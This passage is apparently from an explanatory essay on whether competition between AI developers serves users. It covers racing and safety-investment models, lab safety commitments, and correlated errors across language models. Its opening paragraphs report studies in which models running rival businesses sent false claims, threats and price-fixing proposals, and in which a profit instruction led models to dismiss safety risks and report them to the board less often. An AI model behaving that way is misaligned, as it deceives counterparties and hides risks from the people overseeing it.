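Models can also mislead each other in a competitive market without any special training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 advanced language models running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models were told to run a profitable business and given no instructions about honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices, with false claims the most common. Receiving such an email raised a model's odds of replying with another by 65%, and running low on stock raised its odds of sending one by 58%. More capable models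 were no more likely to send these emails.

These emails went to business rivals, not to customers, who would be the equivalent of users here. Li and colleagues also compared the competitive market with one model running a business alone, but they compared profits, not honesty. Their results show that dishonesty is common in this market, but not how much of it competition causes.

A company's aims can influence an AI system's advice through instructions alone. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models by having them review ambiguous safety reports from a fictional manufacturer, sometimes with an added instruction to maximise profit. The instruction increased the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three of the eight models showed almost no change in how often they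 dismissed the risk, so this effect is not inevitable.

### Why better models can serve users worse

In all these examples, people fail to notice something that matters to them. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, found a problem that can arise even when users always recognise a good answer. Providers in their model care only about market share. Each provider chooses a rule for predicting what users need. Each user then picks at random among the providers that predicted her need correctly, or among all providers if none did.

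In a musical version of the paper's example, three services each recommend one genre, and 60% of listeners want jazz while 40% want classical. The services know nothing else about their listeners. If all three recommended jazz, each would get a third of the market. A service that switched to classical would win the entire 40% who want it, so one switches and the other two stay with jazz. Every listener can then find a service that suits her.

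Better data then lets the services divide listeners into two equal groups. In one group, 60% want classical and 40% want jazz. In the other, 80% want jazz and 20% want classical. One service still caters to the minority in the first group, because 40% is more than a third. In the second group, a service that recommended classical would win only 20% of listeners, so all three recommend jazz. The classical fans in that group, who make up 10% of all listeners, no longer have a service that suits them.

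| Listeners who get the wrong recommendation | One service | Three competing services |
|---|---|---|
| Before the better data | 40% | 0% |
| After the better data | 30% | 10% |

The "one service" column shows the Bayes risk mentioned in the paper's title, which is the lowest error rate a single predictor can achieve with the available information. Better data lowers it from 40% to 30%, but leaves listeners in the competitive market worse off than before. They are still better off than with a single service, so the result doesn't favour monopoly, but it means that improvements in each company's model may not reach users.

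Jagadeesan and colleagues derive a general rule for cases with two possible answers and equally well-known providers. If the minority makes up more than 1/*m* of a group, where *m* is the number of providers, at least one provider gives the minority's answer. Below that share, every provider gives the majority's answer. With three providers, slightly better data that shrinks the minority from 34% to 32% can therefore raise the error rate from zero to 32%, because no provider serves the minority any more. The threshold is 10% with ten providers and 50% with two, so with two providers the minority is never served and users do no better than with one.

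Differences in reputation change the threshold. If one of two providers wins 80% of users whenever both are equally good, the smaller one has little to lose by serving a minority and will try to serve any that exceeds 20% of users. For a minority of 30%, the average error rate is about 14%, compared with 30% when the two providers have equal reputations.

The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with 50,000 photographs, in which competing providers built classifiers on top of existing image-recognition networks. A lone provider made fewer mistakes with a newer network, ResNet50, than with an older one, AlexNet. With three or four competing providers, users also did better when all the providers used ResNet50, but with five or eight, they did better when all used AlexNet.

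The model leaves out prices and the collection of new data, and it assumes that all providers have the same information about each user. It also limits each provider to one answer per user. A chatbot can ask a listener what she likes, or recommend both a jazz album and a classical one, so the problem may be less severe for AI assistants than for classifiers. The problem is more likely to persist where a system must choose a single default for people it can't tell apart.

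*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes several later results on classifiers and on systems that generate text and images. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) showed that when providers of classifiers compete on accuracy, a provider's best strategy depends on what its rivals do as well as on its own accuracy. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) showed that adding generative AI to a platform that relies on human contributors can lower overall welfare, much as adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's journey.

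Raghavan (2024) found that competing generative models tend to produce similar content even when each performs well alone, but that stronger competition can counteract this. Jagadeesan and colleagues' threshold also falls as providers enter the market. More competitors could therefore help reduce sameness. In the example of visible and hidden quality, however, they would not help users detect more of the hidden quality.

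## The case that competition harms: haste, and who moves first

Users rarely see how much testing a company has done, so competition for approval already gives providers a reason to do too little. A race makes this worse because it rewards whoever releases first. A developer that delays a new model by three months to look for dangerous flaws may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. A serious enough failure also hurts people who never used the system, so a user can't protect herself just by choosing a careful provider. Market alignment doesn't help either, because the providers are all tempted to release too soon.

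### A race between equals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

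A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a team that drops its precautions can beat almost any rival.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* × *d*/*μ*. However, the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

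*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, but it gains as much as before by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. Suppose it leads by *Δ* and sets its safety at *s*. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, but it gains nothing by this if *s* − *Δ* is no more than the *s*(1 − *e*) it gets by losing. The strongest team can therefore set its safety as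 high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it takes only 30% of the possible precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
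| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the winner of a five-team race is seldom weak.

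These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one kind of accident, whereas companies release many AI systems, and customers can leave a company after a minor failure. The model is most relevant where an early lead is hard to reverse and a failure would hurt everyone.

### When one developer commits first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels simultaneously. A developer could instead commit to a standard that its rivals see before they choose their own, like the leader in a Stackelberg duopoly. Two illustrations, which do not come from a published model, show that committing first can either raise or lower care.

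In the first example, care is worth more to a company when its rival is also careful, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more. Company *i* chooses care *s*ᵢ and receives a payoff of *s*ᵢ(1 + *s*ⱼ) − *s*ᵢ², where *s*ⱼ is its rival's care. Its best response is (1 + *s*ⱼ)/2, so if the companies move together, each chooses 1. If one company moves first, it knows that its rival will add half a unit of care for each unit it adds itself. The leader's payoff is then 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*², where *s* is its own care, so it chooses 1.5 and the follower chooses 1.25.

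In the second, care is a shared good. A disaster at either company would hurt both, and protection depends on their total care *S*. Each company gets *S* − *S*²/2 − *s*ᵢ²/2, and its best response to the other's care *s*ⱼ is (1 − *s*ⱼ)/2. If they move together, each chooses 1/3. If one moves first, it knows its rival will make up half of any care it leaves out, so it chooses only 1/5 and the follower chooses 2/5.

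| | First company's care | Second company's care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worth more when the rival is careful, moving together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with a leader | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Care as a shared good, moving together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, with a leader | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

In both cases the leader wants its rival to be more careful. It can achieve this by being more careful itself in the first case and less careful in the second.

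Neither illustration has a prize for winning, and in a race a careful leader may lose to a careless follower. Armstrong and colleagues' model can be adapted to test this. If two teams don't know their capabilities, *μ* and *e* both equal 1, and one team commits to a safety level first, that team does best to choose total safety. Its rival then chooses about 0.82, up from 0.5 when neither commits first, because it is already likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The leader wins only a third of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

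The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.54. Each team would therefore prefer the other to go first, and both might wait. These gains also require that the leader be unable to change its choice. Once its rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the leader would gain by cutting its own to about 0.70. A rival that expected this would have been less careful.

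### Suppliers who move first

In much of the AI industry, one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) treat the first company (the generalist) as the leader and the second (the specialist) as the follower. They extend their earlier model of "fine-tuning games", in which the companies could invest in only one quality and there was no regulator.

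In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but if the generalist adds nothing, the specialist can comply alone and still make a tiny profit. The generalist therefore stops investing and still collects half the revenue.

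| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist does. The rule forces the specialist to make up any shortfall, so the generalist creates one, much as the leader does in the shared-good illustration. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires in every game with these quadratic costs, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

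The last row of the table shows that binding both companies can help everyone. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would do better to add only 0.25. Regulation makes both companies keep to the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

The two companies in this model are partners. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition by having one provider supply several rival firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI model in their chatbots. The provider invests in safety first, then bargains with each firm over its fee, and the firms decide how much safety training to add. When the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but the total never falls.

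Rivalry between the firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Suppose there are five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). For every £1 that a firm gains by reducing its accident costs, about 57p comes from its rivals' profits. The firm has a reason to spend money on safety to gain that 57p, even though it adds nothing to the industry's total profits.

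More competition doesn't always increase safety, though. Each firm sells less as rivals enter, so it has less reason to invest. The provider may also invest too little because its fees don't capture all the benefits of a safer model. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a provider that skimped on safety would have less to bargain with when negotiating its fees.

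In Tsoy's model, firms suffer for their own accidents through fines or lost reputation, which is why competition makes them more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a disaster harms every team equally, whoever caused it. Competition might therefore reduce the rude or mistaken replies that customers notice and blame on a particular firm, while making rarer and larger failures more likely. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become less likely as firms collect more data for safety training.

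Safety requirements can also put the leading company at a disadvantage. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how easily newcomers can enter a market when companies must balance these two goals. In one case, an established company has unlimited data and must keep its model's safety loss within a limit *τ*. If the loss from ignoring safety completely is scaled to 1, the company's performance loss is (1 − √*τ*)². A limit of 0.25 leads to a performance loss of 0.25, and a limit of 0.04 leads to a loss of 0.64. A newcomer that the public holds to a looser limit can beat the company's performance more easily. This is good for competition, but it means a leader's higher standards can help a less careful rival catch up.

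### Slowing down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much one company could achieve by slowing down before its rivals do. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

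When the three labs race, each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research. The race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule bound all three labs and maximised their joint payoff, they would use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The difference comes from how much added safety would justify a month's delay in each case. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the race. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces this total by 0.0025, which makes up for the loss from waiting. A lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only a third of the danger, so it needs a reduction of 0.0075. It also gives up some of its chance at the prize, which raises the reduction it needs by another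 0.075, to about 0.083. This is 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

Gan then lets one lab commit to a lower research share and works out how the other two respond.

| First lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to match the first lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
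| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down, as in the first illustration, but only a little. If a lab holds back only slightly, its rivals' response depends on the number of labs and the value of the prize. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times what a lab would have without it for the rivals to slow down.

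These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no contest of this kind can explain a 50% research share. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5–10%, but unlike Gan's, those estimates don't assume a race at full speed. The model also leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the race.

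The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

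If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). They will always race if the danger, measured as a rate of disaster, is lower than this. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing cannot be an equilibrium if the danger is greater than that. Between these two levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

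In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two levels are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, and both firms would do better by pacing. One firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the threshold. If it expects its rival to catch up and then pace alongside it, it waits. If it expects the rival to race on, its future profits are worth 0.3396 if it waits and 0.3448 if it races, so it races for a gain of 1.5%.

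Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm whose newest models stay hidden until deployment can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is between the two levels and can never rise above the upper one, pacing can survive only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Information helps here because it lets a firm respond when its rival stops pacing. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous in an earlier model, where teams choose only once and can use it to judge whether cutting corners would win.

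### What developers have promised

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to tie pausing to its lead over competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones.

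Anthropic's condition resembles the behaviour of the strongest team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes more care as its lead grows. Such a company is least cautious when its rivals are close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. OpenAI's clause is a follower's strategy because it lets OpenAI become less careful in response to less careful rivals. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, so a published policy is a weaker commitment than a Stackelberg leader's.

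Both conditions have a reasonable defence. Gan estimates that a lab that almost stopped its capability research would remove only about a quarter of the danger that a common rule would, and it would probably lose its influence over the technology. Conditional promises can also sustain restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pace with safety because each would race forever if the other stopped doing so. But the threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing and would suffer from the rival's response. OpenAI's clause might deter a company that fears a disaster at OpenAI, but not one that only wants to win.

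Events in September 2026 were more encouraging. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI pledged to match it. The first illustration predicts this pattern, in which one company sets a higher standard and another follows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

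It is hard to know how much of this was due to Anthropic's example. Fudenberg and Koh also report that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require, so the companies also faced outside pressure. Admitting evaluators is probably a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and a rival that matches the smaller commitment may not match the larger one. Still, if evaluators could tell outsiders what a company had built before the company deployed it, they would reduce the secrecy that makes pacing difficult.

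On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, appoint an independent external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. In a November analysis, Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. The signatories left legislation for later. The accord places no limit on speed, so it did not make Amodei's call a common rule.

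More safety work may achieve less than expected if labs face no speed limit. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common speed limit, the chance would be about 4%.

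A common rule also has risks. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. Gan notes that competition law may restrict agreements between rivals, and that a lab could gain by secretly breaking the rule while the others obeyed it. The rule also serves the labs' joint interests, which may differ from their users' interests.

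### The "race to the top"

Some people expect competition to make AI safer through what is often called a "race to the top". They argue that if one developer shows that a careful company can succeed, customers and employees will expect the same care from its rivals, which will then have to improve. This argument relies on the same mechanism as the first illustration.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI system that holds realistic conversations with other models to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave researchers their first alignment measure they could steadily improve on. Rinehart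 reports that scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply in 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, although he calls xAI "a different story altogether".

These results count against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which companies cut every kind of care as they compete. They also suggest that tests like Petri could make competition more useful by measuring part of a model's hidden quality, since companies have more reason to improve what others can measure.

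However, the trend doesn't show that rivalry caused the improvement. A company without competitors would also want models that don't deceive its customers, and the research might have advanced anyway. xAI faced the same rivals as the others, so competition alone does not seem to be enough. Companies may also neglect whatever the test doesn't cover, like the teacher paid according to test scores.

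Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable, and he leaves open whether alignment can improve quickly enough to keep up. Lower scores for bad behaviour are also weak evidence of how long a company tested its model before release, or whether it would have delayed the release if the results had been worse.

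## Do providers' misalignments differ enough to offset each other?

Pressure to win approval and to release early biases every provider in the same direction. Collina and colleagues' guarantee requires the providers' biases to offset each other, so that some weighted average of their utilities is close to the user's. Whether the guarantee applies to real AI companies therefore depends on how much of their misalignment they share.

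### What a shared bias costs

Suppose each provider's utility is the sum of the user's utility *u*, a bias *b* that all the providers share, and a bias of its own. If the providers' own biases cancel out in the weighted average, what remains is

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ = *u* + *b*.

The shared bias may vary with the action and the state, and the constant *c* can remove only an amount that is the same everywhere. The best constant splits the difference between the highest and lowest values of *b*, which leaves

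*ε* = (max *b* − min *b*)/2.

The user's guarantee falls by 2*ε*, the whole range of the shared bias. For the two drug companies that both lost 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribed rest, the guarantee falls by 0.2.

The actual loss can be much smaller than this. Suppose the doctor gets 0.7 for a right decision and 0.5 for a wrong one. She should prescribe a drug to 60% of her patients and rest to the other 40%. She can't identify which treatment each patient needs, but two companies' models can. Both companies want what she wants, except that each gains an extra *b* whenever she prescribes a drug.

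| | Doctor | Each company if *b* is 0.1 | Each company if *b* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models stay silent | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Either model reveals who needs a drug | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

When *b* is 0.1, the companies prefer to reveal the truth and she gets 0.70, more than the 0.60 the theorem guarantees. When *b* is 0.3, they would rather she gave everyone a drug, so silence is an equilibrium and their advice does not help her. The change comes when *b* passes 0.2, which is how much better a right decision is for her than a wrong one. A shared bias may therefore be harmless when it is smaller than the user's stakes but very harmful when it is slightly larger.

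A shared bias can also arise because a provider is missing. Collina and colleagues' medical example assumes that all the relevant drug companies offer models. Suppose there are three, and each gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.1 when she prescribes a rival's. Across the three companies, these interests sum to zero. If the maker of drug C has no model, the average of the other two companies' utilities contains a bonus of 0.05 for drugs A and B and a penalty of 0.1 for drug C. No other weights do better, so *ε* is 0.075 and the guarantee falls by 0.15. Nobody owns treatments such as rest or exercise, so no company has a commercial reason to build a model that favours them.

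The direction of the providers' biases can matter more than the number of providers. Suppose a town councillor is deciding what share of the budget to spend on policing, and the best share depends on facts that several AI systems know. As in Krishna and Morgan's model of experts, each party's loss is the squared distance between the share she chooses and the share that party wants. A weighted average of the providers' losses then equals her loss plus a constant if their biases, averaged with the same weights, are zero.

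If three providers want her to spend 1, 2 and 3 percentage points too much, no weighted average of their preferences matches hers. Adding a fourth provider that wants her to spend 4 points too little makes a match possible, with a weight of 0.8 on the first provider and 0.2 on the fourth. The fourth provider is further from her views than any of the others, but the guarantee doesn't hold without it.

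### How many independent errors it takes

Independent technical errors can also offset each other if there are enough systems. Collina and colleagues bound the number of systems needed using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For any one action and state, the chance that the average of *k* systems' utilities differs from the user's utility by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*kε*²).

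With 10 actions and 10 states there are 100 combinations, so the chance of missing in at least one is at most 200e^(−2*kε*²). This bound is below 5% when *k* exceeds ln(4,000)/(2*ε*²).

| Alignment error (*ε*) | Independent systems needed | Reduction in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 415 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1,659 | 0.1 |

Collina and colleagues name six providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and xAI. Adding Mistral and the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen makes nine. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 0.5 guarantees the user nothing, and under the formula it takes 17 systems to guarantee more than that.

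The formula is conservative because it allows for the largest errors possible on the scale. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 13 independent systems would be enough for an *ε* of 0.1, so a market of nine would come close.

Independence is harder to come by. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of *r* and a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of their average is

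*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

As the number of systems grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. The first stays the same because it reflects a bias the systems share, even though no company intended it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, *ε* stays at about 0.25 however many systems there are. An *ε* of 0.1 would require a correlation below about 0.08.

Collina and colleagues' simulated markets, which had at most six providers, are more encouraging about small numbers of providers. In one market, each provider had the tastes of fans of a different film genre, while the user had average tastes. In most cases, adding a second provider raised the user's utility significantly, and utility tended to rise further as more joined. However, the researchers designed one of the markets so that the user would need several providers to do better. The simulations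 show that a few providers can be enough if their aims differ in the right ways, but they don't show whether real companies' aims differ in those ways.

### Tests with prompts and polls

In several tests, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted combination of language models can match a user better than any one of them. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini played an ordinary person who relies on gut feeling and rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. These ratings served as the user's utility. GPT-4.1 then reworded the prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the scenarios again under each wording. Each variant stood in for a provider that had tried to match the user and missed. A second test used real viewers' average ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset as the target.

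With all 100 variants available, the best combination with non-negative weights had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single variant's on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. When the weights also had to add up to 1, the reductions were 52% and 71%. Adding variants reduced the error, but by less each time. The best combinations used only about 18 variants on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

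The plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single variant. If the variants' errors had been independent and centred on zero, the average of all 100 variants should have been far more accurate than any single one. The variants probably shared a bias, which is unsurprising since one model produced all their ratings. Choosing the weights helped because some variants' errors partly offset others'.

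In another version, the 100 variants came from six characters. For ETHICS these included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, and for MovieLens they were fans of six genres. The results were similar. The researchers also compared nine language models' answers with those of individual Americans in OpinionQA, the survey dataset they used in their later test on demographic groups. They sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. The best combination consistently matched people better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew.

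These tests support the idea that a combination can be closer to a user than any of its parts, but they are weaker evidence about rival companies. In the ETHICS test, GPT-4.1 mini supplied both the user's ratings and the providers', so a mistake it always makes about human morality would appear in both and go unnoticed. MovieLens and OpinionQA avoid this problem by using real people's answers. However, the nine models in OpinionQA date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the tests measured what a company wants its users to do.

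Rewording a prompt might also produce less variety than a real market offers. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) reports experiments in which different AI tools gave substantially different answers, while rewording the same request changed the answers little. Rival companies' models could therefore offset each other's misalignments better than the 100 rewordings did.

Another difficulty is how error is measured. Typical error is the square root of average squared error, so cutting average squared error by 52% cuts typical error by only about 31%. The theorem depends on the largest error, *ε*, which can be far bigger. Suppose a combination is off by 0.02 in 990 scenarios and by 0.8 in the other ten, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its typical error is about 0.08, but *ε* is 0.8, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

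### How alike the models are

The best evidence on independence comes from the mistakes that models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, from the Stanford leaderboard Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

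On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Users may therefore have fewer independent models to consult than the number of companies suggests.

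Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent models might still agree more than random guessing would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at similarity with a more refined measure:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right would agree on 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

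Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The pattern was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

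These results weaken the case for relying on random errors to offset each other. Developers who use similar data and methods are likely to make similar errors, and errors would average out across a few systems only if their correlation were very low. The studies cover models from early 2025 and before, so they don't show how similar the newest models' mistakes are.

However, a rising correlation need not make users worse off. The shared part of the error has a standard deviation of *s*√*r*, so halving the size of errors more than makes up for doubling their correlation. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated job market where firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms that used the latest model from each of five companies hired better than firms that used randomly chosen models, although the latest models were more alike. Similarity still hurt some applicants. When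 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent.

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, with 1 meaning identical. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and they used some of the same phrases when describing the same iPhone case.

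These scores are much higher than the typical score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. Using the original answers, they found that pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, so the least similar models in Jiang and colleagues' study were about as alike as answers with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the score for unrelated requests as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline.

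Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They don't claim that models are diverse. But "time" was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same requests, it is hard to tell whether the similarity is particular to models or reflects what people commonly say. Kim and colleagues cite a study that included people, Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

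### Similar answers and different aims

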